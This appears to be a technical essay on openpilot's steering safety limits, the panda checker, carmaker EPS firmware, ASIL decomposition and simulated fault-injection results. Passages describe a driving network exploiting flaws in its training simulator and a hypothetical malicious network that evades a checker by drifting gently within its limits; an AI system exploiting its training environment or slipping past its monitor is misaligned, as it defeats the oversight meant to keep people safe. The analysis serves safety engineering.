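The request takes time to reach the new limit because it can fall by only 7 units per message. If the driver suddenly resists with 150 units while openpilot is requesting 384, the request takes 29 messages, or 0.29 seconds, to fall to 184.

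Radabaugh's patent for Chrysler cars describes a similar reduction inside the EPS, though that ceiling never reaches zero as openpilot's does. openpilot makes its full reduction even on a car whose EPS makes none. If the EPS also makes a reduction, the driver benefits from both.

Newer Hyundais, which have a faster version of the CAN bus, have a maximum of 270 and an allowance of 250. On these cars, openpilot's limit starts to fall when the driver resists with 250 units and reaches zero at 385. The driver's torque is in the units of the car's own sensor, so these numbers are not enough to determine which car is easier to override or whether openpilot meets its target of 3 N·m. That would require measuring the torque at the wheel.

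Toyota's settings contain no driver-torque rule. The gap rule may partly make up for this, because if the EPS reduces its motor torque when the driver resists, openpilot has to lower its request too. In that case, the car's firmware controls when the steering yields to the driver, and the add-on only keeps its own request from building up in the meantime.

### Angle control needs more code

An add-on that requests a steering angle has to limit the angle and how quickly it changes, rather than just cap the torque. These limits have to change with the car's speed, so they depend on a correct speed reading.

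The 2024 tests for Ford give an idea of the extra work. The panda requires three of the four coefficients in Ford's path message to be zero, leaving only the curvature. That is a neat way to save code, since nobody has to work out safe limits for combinations of all four. Three further rules apply to the curvature:

- At 25 meters per second and above, it can grow by no more than 0.0001 per meter in each message. At lower speeds, it can grow faster.
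- Above 10 meters per second, it must stay within 0.002 per meter of the curvature that the car is actually driving, or move back toward it.
- The speed readings from two of the car's control units must agree within 2 meters per second. If they don't, the panda withdraws control.

The panda calculates the actual curvature by dividing the yaw rate by the speed, so it has to check several sensor signals for corruption. The Honda steering check needs no sensor signals.

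At 20 messages a second, the growth limit allows the curvature to change by 0.002 per meter each second. At 30 meters per second, this is a lateral jerk of 30² × 0.002 = 1.8 m/s³, well below the 5 m/s³ in the ISO standard and the UN rules. An error growing at that rate takes 1.5 seconds to move the car 1 meter. But these three rules don't stop the error from growing further, and after 1.7 seconds its lateral acceleration passes 3 m/s². The rule about the actual curvature doesn't help if the car accurately follows the wrong request, and the only absolute maximum in the tests, 0.02 per meter, is far too high to help at that speed. In 2024, therefore, only Ford's firmware or the driver could usefully limit a lasting error in a Ford at highway speed.

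openpilot's older code for the Tesla Model S had a related weakness. It limited how far the requested steering angle could move in each message, using a table with entries for 0, 5 and 15 meters per second. Above 15, the permitted step stayed the same, at 0.3 degrees when turning away from center. Ignoring tire slip, the same step produces four times as much lateral jerk at 30 meters per second as at 15.

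comma.ai redesigned this part of the safety code when it added the Tesla Model 3 and Model Y. According to the 2025 release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9*, the new limits keep the maximum lateral acceleration and jerk the same at all speeds. In terms of curvature κ and speed v, this means

|κ| ≤ a_max / v²

|change in κ per second| ≤ j_max / v²

The release notes don't include the values of a_max and j_max. With the ISO figures of 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³, a wheelbase of 2.7 meters, a steering ratio of 15 to 1 and no tire slip, the limits at the steering wheel would be:

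| Speed | Tightest turn | Largest steering-wheel angle | Fastest change of angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 33 m | 70° | 116° per second |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 133 m | 17° | 29° per second |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 300 m | 8° | 13° per second |

The redesign also improved ordinary driving, because a limit based on physics can be looser in town and still be safe on the highway. comma.ai planned to move the 2023 and later RAV4, Ford and Nissan cars to the same scheme.

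The new limits depend on an accurate speed reading. If the panda read 20 meters per second while the car was doing 30, it would permit the 133-meter turn, which would produce an acceleration of 6.75 m/s² at the true speed, more than twice the intended maximum. Under Ford's rule that two speed readings must agree within 2 meters per second, one wrong reading could raise the permitted acceleration by about 15 percent at 30 meters per second. The rule would not catch a fault that affects both readings equally.

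Angle control can also make the add-on responsible for parts of the driver override that it doesn't handle on an old Honda. On Nissans, openpilot's message includes a torque value that, according to a comment in the 2024 code, sets how hard the driver can push before the EPS stops steering. The proposed code for the Genesis GV80 has to reduce torque during an override the way the stock system does.

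| | Honda, torque | Toyota, torque | Ford, curvature | Tesla Model 3 and Y, angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Ceiling set by the add-on | None | 1,500 units | 0.02 per meter | A fixed lateral acceleration |
| Limit on the rate of change | None | 15 units per message | Depends on speed | A fixed lateral jerk |
| Comparison with the car's response | None | 350 units from motor torque | 0.002 per meter from actual curvature | – |
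| Main readings behind the steering limits | None | Motor torque | Two speeds, yaw rate | Speed |

### The RAV4's lane-tracing interface

The clearest written example of openpilot relying on a carmaker's limit is in newer Toyotas. The 2023–24 RAV4 takes steering requests as an angle instead of a torque, through Toyota's lane-centering function, Lane Tracing Assist.

The 2024 code limits how fast openpilot can change that angle, with a looser limit at low speed than at high speed. A comment beside the values works out the effect at 75 mph:

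| Limit applied at 75 mph | Turning further | Returning to center |
|---|---|---|
| High-speed limit, as intended | 7.5° per second, about 2.0 m/s³ | 13° per second, about 3.5 m/s³ |
| Low-speed limit, the worst case | 15° per second, about 4.0 m/s³ | 18° per second, about 4.9 m/s³ |

The worst case could occur if the safety code read the speed as far too low. The developers accepted it because the EPS "has its own internal limits at all speeds", which the comment describes as tighter. On a Camry and a RAV4, they had observed that the EPS changed its torque by no more than about 1,500 units per second under this interface.

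The comment compares a change in torque with a change in angle, which aren't directly comparable. The RAV4's listed maximum allows a rough check. If 1,500 units produce 1.93 m/s², and a unit means the same under both interfaces, 1,500 units per second is a jerk of about 1.9 m/s³. That is below every figure in the table, which supports the developers' claim. The EPS would keep the car's response gentle even if openpilot's limit were twice as loose as intended.

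How much this matters depends on how much the car's tires slip. The comment's worst case of 4.9 m/s³ is just inside the ISO recommendation of 5. Simple geometry, without tire slip, gives nearly 10 m/s³ for a car with the RAV4's wheelbase. The comment's figure presumably includes slip, which is considerable at 75 mph. If it overestimates slip, only the EPS's limit keeps the car within the ISO figure in the worst case.

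The developers based their assumption on observations of two models. Toyota has not promised them that it will keep the limit, and later steering firmware could change it. Still, they wrote the assumption down next to the numbers that depend on it, so anyone adding support for another Toyota can test whether it still holds. A figure like this one would strengthen the old Honda argument.

### Testing the safety code

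The safety firmware is small enough for comma.ai to hold it to stricter rules than the rest of openpilot. C, the language of the firmware, makes up about an eighth of the code in *opendbc*, and most of the rest is Python. The project's automated tests include:

- A program that searches the source code for errors and for violations of MISRA C:2012, a set of rules that excludes legal but error-prone uses of C.
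- A compiler that treats its own warnings as errors.
- Unit tests for every supported car variant, which feed messages to the safety code and check whether it allows or blocks them.
- A requirement that the unit tests run every line of the safety code at least once.
- Mutation tests, which deliberately introduce faults to find out whether a test catches them.

The unit tests can be thorough. One Ford test tries about 14,500 combinations of message values, speeds and control states. Another checks 8,000 pairs of speed readings to confirm that the panda withdraws control whenever the two readings differ by more than 2 meters per second.

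Tests can run every line of code without trying every situation, and they can run a line containing the wrong limit without revealing the error. The mutation test listed in *opendbc* shows that the MISRA checker detects violations of the coding rules, but it doesn't show that the unit tests would detect a change to a steering limit.

comma.ai also replays recorded drives to catch accidental changes. When sunnyhaibin proposed support for the Genesis GV80, an automated check ran 260 recorded segments from 28 groups of Hyundai models through the new code and reported no change in behavior. According to *openpilot Documentation*, the company has additional tests that run on the panda hardware, and it keeps ten comma devices in a closet continuously replaying drives. It also tests each release in a car.

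All the automated tests compare the code with what its developers intended. The Ford tests use the same value, 0.0001 per meter, that the safety code is supposed to enforce. Every test would still pass if that value were too high for an ordinary driver to handle. Only tests in a car, such as comma.ai's injection tests, can show whether it is.

### What modified versions may change

In the blog post on its safety model, comma.ai encouraged people to experiment with the driving models, controls, interface, sensors and device hardware. It asked them to leave only the panda code and the driver monitoring unchanged, because it considered the network and the main computer irrelevant to functional safety.

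The *Safety* page now has more detailed rules. A modified version, or fork, may not weaken driver monitoring or the checks for excessive actuation. It may change the vehicle safety code, but if it does, it can't use the openpilot trademark and must keep the full set of safety tests, add tests for its changes, and pass them all. comma.ai bans forks that break these rules, and their users, from its servers.

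Requiring the tests is more practical than forbidding all changes, because support for a new car often needs new safety code. But a developer who raises a limit can also raise the value in the test so that it still passes. The rule therefore works well against accidents but does little against bad judgment. A ban can discourage violations but can't technically prevent them, since a fork can run without comma.ai's servers.

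sunnypilot's *Prohibited Safety Modifications* lists what one fork's official versions will not do. They will not reduce driver monitoring, keep control of the gas and brakes after the driver presses the brake pedal, or resume that control automatically when the driver releases it. The two brake-pedal rules cover speed control only. Read literally, they would allow steering to continue while the driver brakes, although in comma.ai's own model the brake has to cancel everything. A driver who switches from openpilot to a fork therefore can't assume that the brake pedal also ends the steering.

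### Why comma.ai added its own limits

Capping a steering request and limiting how fast it can change takes only a few lines of code, but it takes time to find the right values for hundreds of models, each with its own tires, steering gear and motor, and to test how drivers cope when something goes wrong. openpilot avoids repeating much of that work by staying within the maximum that the carmaker chose for its stock system. The Honda safety code is the extreme case because it contains no steering values.

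comma.ai nevertheless decided that the carmakers' limits were not enough by themselves. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, the company wrote the panda's additional limits after injection testing, in which testers deliberately send the car a wrong request and watch what it does. The post gives no results, so it isn't clear which cars needed the extra protection or how badly. The company's reasoning about testing is persuasive, though. Ten miles without trouble can't distinguish a system that fails every thousand miles from one that fails every million, whereas a deliberate fault shows the worst case right away.

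Another reason to cap torque in the panda is that some steering units, apparently including Subaru's, accept more torque than the stock system requests. The carmaker may never have tested that extra torque with ordinary drivers. A cap at the stock maximum blocks requests for it and takes very little code. Even if the cap has a mistake, the car is unlikely to steer harder than the EPS allows, because the steering firmware still applies its own limit afterward.

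The panda can also do harm by wrongly blocking openpilot's messages in a bend, because the car then loses its automatic steering. comma.ai's 2018 requirements treated a sudden loss of steering as a hazard with its own 1-second target, although the company's blog post describes doing nothing as "always a safe option" for a level 2 system. If the torque vanished at once, a RAV4 using its full 1.93 m/s² to hold a bend would drift 0.9 meters, enough to reach the line in a typical lane, in 0.97 seconds. The Korean Kona Electric, at 2.50 m/s², would take 0.85 seconds. Both narrowly miss the target, so the more steering a car allows, the more important it is that the add-on's checks never block a correct request.

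## What the limits do and do not catch when a neural network steers

The panda and the steering firmware apply the same limits to a steering request whether it comes from a hand-written program or a neural network. This makes the limits an attractive safeguard for learned steering, because people can trust a cap on the network's output without understanding the network. The limits restrict how suddenly a network can steer the car wrongly, but they do much less about a gentle error that lasts, and nothing when the network fails to request steering the car needs.

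### The argument, premise by premise

The safety argument for learned steering has four premises:

1. Engineers cannot verify a neural network the way they verify ordinary code.
2. Every steering request passes through limits that are simple enough to verify.
3. The network cannot change those limits.
4. A car that stays within the limits never changes its path faster than an attentive driver can correct.

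If premises 2 to 4 hold, an attentive driver can correct even the network's worst sudden action. Premise 1 only explains why anyone would want such an argument.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarizes ISO 26262 as calling for written safety requirements for the software, followed by tests of each unit and of the units together. This works well for a steering limit. comma.ai's notes for *openpilot 0.11* describe the safety checks as threshold comparisons, so the company now tests only the values around each threshold, which cut test time by 31 percent. A driving network has no known thresholds to test around. A single pair of images in comma.ai's training simulator contains 2 × 3 × 128 × 256 = 196,608 numbers, and nobody can list in advance the combinations that would produce a wrong path.

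The learned share of the software has also grown. *openpilot 0.10* dropped the last hand-written path optimizer for steering in 2025. Version 0.11 replaced the hand-coded driving simulator with a learned one on March 17, 2026, according to *comma.ai openpilot*, a third-party overview. comma.ai reports that networks trained in the old simulator learned to exploit its flaws. The company expects that a driving network smaller than the new simulator will not do this, but an outsider would have trouble checking that.

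The argument makes no assumption about how the network works, so it would hold even for an untrained network that produced random numbers. comma.ai has overhauled its training method twice since 2025, and neither change affected this part of the safety case.

Evidence for premise 2 has improved as well. The notes for version 0.11 describe mutation tests of the safety tests, in which a program deliberately introduces errors into the safety code and checks that a test fails. If these errors include changes to the steering limits, the mutation tests would expose safety tests that miss the change. A run now takes 30 seconds instead of 45 minutes, so developers can repeat it often.

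Premise 3 holds for the network, but less completely for the computer that runs it. On some cars, the steering message includes settings that change how the EPS behaves, such as Ford's precision mode or the torque at which a Nissan gives way to the driver. Hand-written code sets those fields, so a bad network output cannot alter them. A fault elsewhere in the main computer might alter them, unless the panda checks those fields too.

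Premise 4 is the weakest because it depends on the car and the driver. At the full ISO limit, a driver has only about 0.9 seconds before the car is a meter off its path.

comma.ai draws a broader conclusion in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*. It writes that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network", or on anything else running on the main device. Much depends on the word "functional", because ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) expressly excludes a system's nominal performance, meaning how well it does its job when nothing has failed. A network that mistakes a seam in the asphalt for a lane line has not malfunctioned in this sense. It has computed exactly what its training led it to compute. comma.ai's statement can therefore be true of such an error while the car drives into the next lane.

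The statement is too strong even in the narrow sense. A memory fault in the main computer could add a small constant offset to every steering request. That is a malfunction, but the offset would pass through the panda and the EPS because it is well within their limits. Only the driver or a check on the main computer could protect against it.

### A simple checker for a complex doer

Safety engineers call this arrangement doer and checker. The doer is a complex component that performs the task, and the checker is a simple one that blocks unsafe outputs. Engineers can concentrate their most rigorous work on the checker. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes a runtime monitor of this kind as a small trusted base for self-driving cars.

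The doer can go without rigorous engineering only if it cannot overrule the checker and the checker covers every hazard the doer could cause. A useful test is to imagine a doer that is trying to crash the car and knows exactly how the checker works. A malicious driving network couldn't jerk the wheel past the limit, but it could steer gently into oncoming traffic, so the network itself is safety-critical for that hazard.

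A steering limit errs by allowing too much, whereas simple checkers usually err by blocking too much. The EPS has no information about the road's shape, so it has to permit any steering that an ordinary bend might require, even where the road is straight.

Jackson and colleagues suggest a way for a monitor to check more than the size of a steering request without becoming as complex as the system it monitors. The main controller must supply evidence that its proposed action is safe, and the monitor only checks that evidence. For lane centering, the evidence might be the measured positions of the lane lines. openpilot already detects lane lines for its display, so comparing them with the chosen path would take little extra work. But the lines and the path come from the same camera images, so a misleading image could make both wrong.

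### Splitting an ASIL requirement

ISO 26262 formalizes this idea as ASIL decomposition, in which two redundant parts share a safety requirement so that one or both can meet a lower level than the original. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) applies this approach to transformers, the type of neural network that openpilot's driving policy also uses. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one at ASIL D and one with no ASIL at all. The second option is the natural choice for learned steering, with the limit meeting the full ASIL D requirement and the network having no rating.

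*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a cheaper combination, in which a monitor built to ASIL B watches an AI component responsible for an ASIL D function, with a verified safe state as backup. An ASIL D requirement can be split into two ASIL B requirements. If the monitor meets one, something else has to meet the other, and the monitor was meant to avoid the problem of rating the network at B. The safe-state mechanism might meet the second requirement, but only if stopping the function is safe.

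Splitting also requires the parts to be sufficiently independent. If they aren't, each one inherits the original ASIL, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* distinguishes independence from freedom from interference, a weaker property that means a failure in a lower-rated part can't spread to a higher-rated one and break a safety requirement. Independence also rules out a common cause that could make both parts fail together.

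The add-on meets some of these conditions better than a carmaker's own system might, because the people who wrote the steering firmware had nothing to do with the network.

| Condition | openpilot's main software and the EPS | openpilot's main software and the panda |
|---|---|---|
| Separate processors | Yes | Yes, but in one device on newer hardware |
| Different developers | Yes | No |
| A network error cannot change the limit | Yes | Yes |
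| No shared inputs | Not fully; both use the car's speed | Not fully; both use the car's speed |
| Limit engineered to ASIL D | Plausible, but unconfirmed for the limit itself | No |
| Limit blocks every unsafe request | No | No |

The last row matters most. Splitting a requirement makes sense when the hazard can occur only if both parts fail. A violent swerve meets that condition because the network has to request it and the limit has to fail to block it. But the network can cause a slow drift by itself, even when the limit works perfectly.

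*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written from experience of developing the standard, warns that companies do not always apply the method as the standard intended. The method addresses systematic failures, such as design mistakes, and does not lower the requirements for random hardware failures. Nobody has published an analysis of failures that could affect openpilot and the EPS together. Their independence is plausible, but a carmaker would have to demonstrate it.

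### ISO/PAS 8800 and the network itself

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), published in December 2024, addresses the part of the problem that the limits leave open. It applies to AI in series-production road vehicles and covers "output insufficiencies" as well as design errors and hardware faults, so its scope includes a network that works as trained but produces a bad output.

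ISO/PAS 8800 supplements ISO 26262. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI models, while ISO 26262 still covers conventional components, even those that are part of an AI system. In learned steering, the torque limit would therefore come under ISO 26262 and the network under ISO/PAS 8800, so showing that the limit meets ISO 26262 would not show that the network meets ISO/PAS 8800.

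The table of contents from ISO lists architectural measures, technical safety measures during operation, and the retraining, revalidation and reapproval of a model. A steering limit could count as an architectural measure, but a manufacturer would also need evidence about the network's outputs and would have to review that evidence after retraining. comma.ai, by contrast, invites people to experiment freely with the driving models.

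openpilot is not something a carmaker installs in series production, so ISO/PAS 8800 is at most a benchmark for it. comma.ai's *Safety* page cites ISO 26262 but not ISO/PAS 8800. The document is also young, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

### Three ways for the steering to go wrong

In their lane-centering analysis, Becker and colleagues list eight ways a command that points in the right direction can still be unsafe. It can be missing, too strong, too weak, too long, too short, too early, too late, or carried out incorrectly. A ceiling caps commands that are too strong, and a rate limit slows their onset. Neither supplies a missing command or ends one that has lasted too long.

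The analysts also rated the resulting hazards for level 2 systems, separately for systems that keep the driver engaged and systems that don't.

| Failure | Hazard in the lane-centering analysis | ASIL, driver engaged | ASIL, driver not engaged | Effect of a steering limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jerk | Too much steering | D | D | Reduces and slows it |
| Slow drift out of the lane | Too much steering | D | D | Almost none |
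| Missed bend | Too little steering | B | D | None |
| Steering stops unexpectedly | Loss of lane centering | B | D | None, except a possible gradual fade |

The torque ramp almost eliminates the effect of brief steering errors. Suppose the network misreads a shadow and requests a full left turn for a tenth of a second. On a Toyota with a ramp of 15 units every 10 milliseconds, the error can add at most 150 units, a tenth of the maximum. In the 2022 RAV4, that corresponds to about 0.2 m/s² of lateral acceleration, after which the request falls again. If the error lasts longer, the car does leave its path, but slowly enough that an alert driver has a reasonable chance of correcting it.

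**A slow drift.** Now suppose the network follows the wrong line and steers a little too far left, with a constant error of 0.3 m/s². The time to move 1 meter is

t = √(2 × 1 ÷ 0.3) = 2.6 seconds

The error is a tenth of the ISO limit. At 30 meters per second, it corresponds to a turn with a 3,000-meter radius, or about three-quarters of a degree at the steering wheel of a car with a 2.7-meter wheelbase and a 15-to-1 steering ratio. Even the Honda CR-V with the lowest listed maximum, 0.27 m/s², would take only 0.1 seconds longer to move the same meter.

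Capping the size of the steering request cannot fix this. A road that slopes 3 percent to one side pulls a car sideways at about 0.3 m/s², so the software needs that much steering just to drive straight. For a steady error to take 10 seconds to move the car 1 meter, the cap would have to be 0.02 m/s². At 30 meters per second, the car could then follow only bends with a radius of 45 kilometers or more.

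An attentive driver can correct a drift easily. After 2.6 seconds, the car is moving sideways at less than 0.8 m/s, and a correction of 3 m/s² stops the sideways motion within another 0.1 meters. If the driver looks away for five seconds, the car drifts 3.75 meters off its path, a full lane. Protection against drift therefore depends on driver monitoring and the quality of the network.

comma.ai does train the network to recover from such errors. During training, it adds noise to the steering and the lateral acceleration, and its simulator can push the car a meter to one side and let the network bring it back. This should help when the network sees that the car is off center. It won't help if the network has misread where the center is, because the network will then steer steadily toward the wrong place.

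**A failure to steer.** On a level road at 30 meters per second, a bend with a 500-meter radius requires 30² ÷ 500 = 1.8 m/s². If all of that steering vanished at once, the car would be 1 meter off its line after

t = √(2 × 1 ÷ 1.8) = 1.05 seconds

The car would reach the lane marking, 0.9 meters away in a typical lane, in 1.0 second. If openpilot's main software were still working and reduced the torque as fast as it is allowed to for a Toyota, a RAV4 would take about 1.3 seconds to move the full meter. If the device lost power, the torque might not fade even that gradually, depending on how the EPS responds when messages stop.

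A network that misses the bend is harder to notice than one that shuts off, because openpilot can warn the driver when it disengages. If the network wrongly requests straight steering, every message is still valid and the request is far below the limit, so neither the panda nor the EPS reports a fault.

### Is doing nothing always safe?

comma.ai's view that doing nothing is always safe at level 2 goes with a rule for drivers. They should never rely on the car to start or continue an action, only on the car not to jerk the wheel or carry on after they have pressed the brake.

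This position makes engineering sense because a system that must keep steering after a fault needs redundant parts. Becker and colleagues illustrate such a design with three controllers that vote, duplicated power supplies, and a second way to turn the car if the steering motor fails. openpilot is one device that sends requests to one EPS, so its developers can make it stop reliably but can't guarantee that it will keep steering after a fault.

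The *Safety* page accordingly describes openpilot as a "failsafe passive system". Becker and colleagues use the term fail-passive for a system that disengages after a fault, takes no further action, and doesn't interfere with other systems. They consider this design generally suitable for level 2 if the system ensures that the driver stays engaged. If it doesn't, they call for detailed analysis of the specific uses and of how the car communicates with the driver. Brewer and colleagues treat a disengaged driver as foreseeable misuse, so a developer can't dismiss the case by pointing to the instructions.

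The ASIL rating for unexpected loss of lane centering likewise rises from B with an engaged driver to D with a disengaged one. Even a B rating means that the analysts saw a risk that needs engineering, so "always" is too strong.

The driver in the 500-meter bend has to be ready to steer, not just watching the road. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which disengaged drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a lane-departure warning, and others in which drivers took around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. Even in the faster study, some cars went about a meter over the line. A driver who starts steering 0.7 seconds after the loss has 0.3 seconds left before the car reaches the lane marking, and one who takes several seconds cannot stay in the lane.

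Low steering limits change the problem but don't remove it. The Honda Civic, with a listed maximum of 0.40 m/s², could not hold this bend even when everything worked, so its driver would already need to be steering. A more capable car usually handles the bend alone, so its driver has less reason to be ready when it fails. The system can safely do nothing only if the driver can take over the steering within about a second.

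### Fault injection in simulation

The most relevant recent experiment is by Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. They connected openpilot 0.9.7 to MetaDrive, a driving simulator, and had a car approach slower traffic at 50 mph in six scenarios. To imitate a misleading patch on the road, they altered the network's requested curvature while the car drove over a chosen area. They ran each scenario 10 times from each of two starting distances, for a total of 120 runs per type of fault.

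The altered curvature corresponded to a steering adjustment of up to 10 degrees. If that angle was measured at the steering wheel, a car with a 2.7-meter wheelbase and a 15-to-1 steering ratio would have a lateral acceleration of about 2.2 m/s² at that speed. Even the largest errors could therefore stay within the ISO limit of 3 m/s².

| Safeguards against the curvature fault | Accidents prevented |
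|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Driver with a 2.5-second reaction time | 48.3% |
| The same driver plus a range check on commands | 45.8% |
| Automatic emergency braking with its own sensor | 40.8% |
| Driver, range check and that braking system | 53.3% |
| A second neural network that could take over | 40.0% |

The simulation had no panda, so a range check took its place and blocked any command outside a preset range. The check made no measurable difference. The result was worse by three runs out of 120 with it, which could easily be chance. This fits the argument about drift, because a check on size should have little effect on an error that stays within the permitted range.

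However, it is only indirect evidence about steering firmware. The simulation contained no production EPS, and Chen and colleagues specify thresholds for their check only for acceleration and braking. They also tested a version of openpilot from before the 2025 change in training.

The driver's reaction time mattered more than the check. With the driver as the only safeguard, the prevention rate was 77.5 percent at a reaction time of 1.0 second and 40 percent at 3.5 seconds. The rate rose from 48.3 percent at 2.5 seconds to 52.5 percent at 3.0, so differences of a few points mean little. The simulated driver began reacting only after a lane-departure warning or when the car was predicted to come within half a meter of the line. A real driver might notice earlier if holding the wheel, or much later if looking at a phone.

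Two other results are reasons for caution about adding a more sophisticated checker. When Chen and colleagues falsified the distance to the vehicle ahead, their second neural network reduced forward collisions from 82.5 to 1.7 percent of runs, but lane departures and side collisions rose from 17.5 to 65.8 percent. When they combined distance and curvature faults, the driver alone prevented 69.2 percent of accidents, but the driver with the range check prevented only 38.3 percent. Adding automatic braking as well raised prevention to about 50 percent, still below the driver alone. Chen and colleagues attribute that shortfall to the braking system overriding the driver, but they don't explain the larger drop with the range check. A checker that intervenes at the wrong moment can evidently do harm, as a panda would if it blocked a correct request in a bend.

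Valid but unsafe commands were already a problem in *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018), which fed openpilot faulty sensor data at moments that a hazard analysis had identified as critical. openpilot sometimes issued unsafe commands despite its driver alerts, and the controller failed to detect a significant share of the resulting hazards. The network can also make errors without an attacker or a broken sensor. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) tests openpilot in another simulator, CARLA, in scenes whose ordinary surroundings can mislead lane detection.

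A closed-track test on a car running its production steering firmware would be more direct, provided it injected gradual network errors as well as sudden ones.

### Crash records

Crash statistics can't yet show how often lane centering fails. Becker and colleagues found no code for such failures in two US crash databases, so they turned to recalls and car owners' complaints. Those sources can reveal that a system failed, but not how often it fails per mile.

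NHTSA's 2026 investigation of comma devices concerns crashes into vehicles ahead in the same lane, so it doesn't separate abrupt steering errors from gradual ones either. If the limits work as intended, the remaining steering-related crashes should mostly involve drift or missing steering, with few sudden swerves. Investigators could test that prediction with openpilot's driving logs, which can record the steering request alongside the car's speed and lateral acceleration. They would need logs from a representative set of crashes and near misses, including those where the driver recovered in time.

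## The conditions on which the protection depends

Steering firmware limits sudden errors only if the car and the messages it receives meet several conditions. The carmaker controls most of these conditions when it builds the car. After an owner installs an add-on, nobody controls all of them, and the protection can disappear without any change to openpilot's code.

### Requests must use the driver-assistance interface

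Many cars accept steering requests from a parking function as well as from lane centering. The parking function may use far more torque, because the tires of a stationary car are hard to turn.

NHTSA measured the difference on a 2011 Ford Explorer by testing it with the power steering working and then disconnected. Testers steered back and forth at steady speeds until they had turned the steering wheel about 180 degrees or reached a lateral acceleration of about 0.8 g (7.8 m/s²).

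| Speed | Peak force without assistance | Peak force with assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 73–80 lb (325–356 N) | 2.2–5.2 lb (10–23 N) |
| 5 mph | 24–26 lb (107–116 N) | 3.5–3.7 lb (16 N) |
| 20 mph | 33–43 lb (147–191 N) | 4.0–6.0 lb (18–27 N) |
| 40 mph | 47–53 lb (209–236 N) | 4.2–7.2 lb (19–32 N) |

Turning a 38-centimeter steering wheel while the car is stationary takes 62 to 68 N·m of torque, and the motor normally supplies nearly all of it. That is about 20 times the 3 N·m limit in openpilot's GM code. At 40 mph, 40 to 45 N·m was enough to turn the Explorer at about 0.8 g, close to the limit of ordinary tires' grip. A motor that could use its full parking torque at that speed could therefore steer the car about as hard as the tires allow.

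comma.ai tested a parking function at high speed in a Prius on a closed airstrip. When the testers deliberately injected faults, they thought the car was going to roll over. The company concluded that the wheel can turn so fast that the car leaves the road or flips before even an attentive driver reacts. The firmware's normal response to the driver's hands would not help, because the steering unit would be working far outside the conditions its engineers designed for.

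The company also concluded that no safety code outside the EPS could make this use safe on a highway, even if it ran on a separate controller built to ASIL D, because the code would have to rely on the car's steering-angle sensor.

comma.ai published no measurements from the test. It wrote that parking torque is "orders of magnitude" away from what highway steering needs. The Explorer's figures suggest a smaller gap, roughly 13 to 1 for a gentle bend that requires 0.9 m/s², but they support the conclusion. A driver who can apply 10 or 20 N·m will not overcome a motor that can apply 60.

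comma.ai has no objection to using parking functions at low speed. Its official version of openpilot steers only through the messages that the steering manufacturer provides for driver assistance.

### Speed and driver torque must read true

The firmware selects its steering limit based on the vehicle speed it receives from another control unit, and it uses the torque sensor to detect when the driver is overriding the software. If either reading is wrong, the firmware can apply its rules correctly and still allow too much steering.

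A power-steering specification in the files of an NHTSA investigation shows how one manufacturer handled bad readings. The specification covers ordinary power assistance, but a limit on steering requests from driver-assistance software uses some of the same signals.

| What the steering unit detects | What it does |
|---|---|
| Three missing messages from the engine computer, which supplies the vehicle speed | Gives the low level of assistance meant for highway speed |
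| A speed value marked invalid or unknown | Gives the same highway-level assistance |
| Two torque-sensor channels that disagree in 19 consecutive checks, 1 millisecond apart | Removes assistance and turns on a warning light |
| A lateral acceleration above 30 m/s² | Keeps assisting, but stops monitoring the steering for friction |

When the speed signal is missing, it is sensible for the power steering unit to assume highway speed. A driver who is parking then has to work harder to turn the wheel, but assuming a low speed would give a car on the highway far too much assistance. For the same reason, when the speed is missing, the firmware should either hold steering requests to the limit it uses at highway speed or reject them.

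These checks catch readings that are missing, marked invalid or impossible, such as a lateral acceleration of 30 m/s² (about 3 g, several times what a car on ordinary tires can produce). They would miss a speed reading of 20 mph in a car traveling at 70, because 20 mph is a plausible speed. To catch that error, the EPS would need a second, independent indication of speed, such as engine speed, which Becker and colleagues suggest using for comparison.

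A false torque reading affects the driver directly. In the earlier example of an oversized request, the firmware lowered its ceiling and added assistance as soon as the driver pushed back. If the sensor had been stuck at zero, the firmware would have done neither. The driver's 3 N·m would have canceled the motor's 3 N·m, leaving no torque to steer the car back.

This is why the steering unit in the specification compares two torque channels and can react within about 20 milliseconds. A car traveling at 30 meters per second covers 0.6 meters in that time.

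The protection also requires that an add-on not interfere with the signals the firmware needs, such as the car's speed. openpilot's device is connected to the wiring that carries these signals, so a badly written add-on could disturb them. The panda's rules about which messages may reach the car therefore matter even when the steering request is correct.

### The firmware must be the manufacturer's own

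Some people run modified steering firmware or fit hardware that intercepts the steering unit's signals. comma.ai warns that badly done modifications can leave the driver unable to steer, no matter how hard they pull on the wheel.

The limits and maximum lateral accelerations known for production cars may not apply to a modified car, and the carmaker's tests with ordinary drivers do not apply to it. The panda cannot fully make up for this, because on most torque-control cars it checks the number of units in the steering message, not the newton-meters of torque at the wheel. If the modified car produces more torque for the same number of units, a request can pass every check in the panda and still turn the car harder than openpilot's developers intended.

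The person at risk may not be the one who modified the steering unit. A later buyer has no obvious way to tell from the driver's seat that the unit no longer works as the manufacturer designed it to.

### The steering unit must be sound

Carmakers engineer power steering to a high standard, but it does fail. Two kinds of failure matter here, and they affect the argument differently: the motor can stop assisting the driver, or it can steer without a command.

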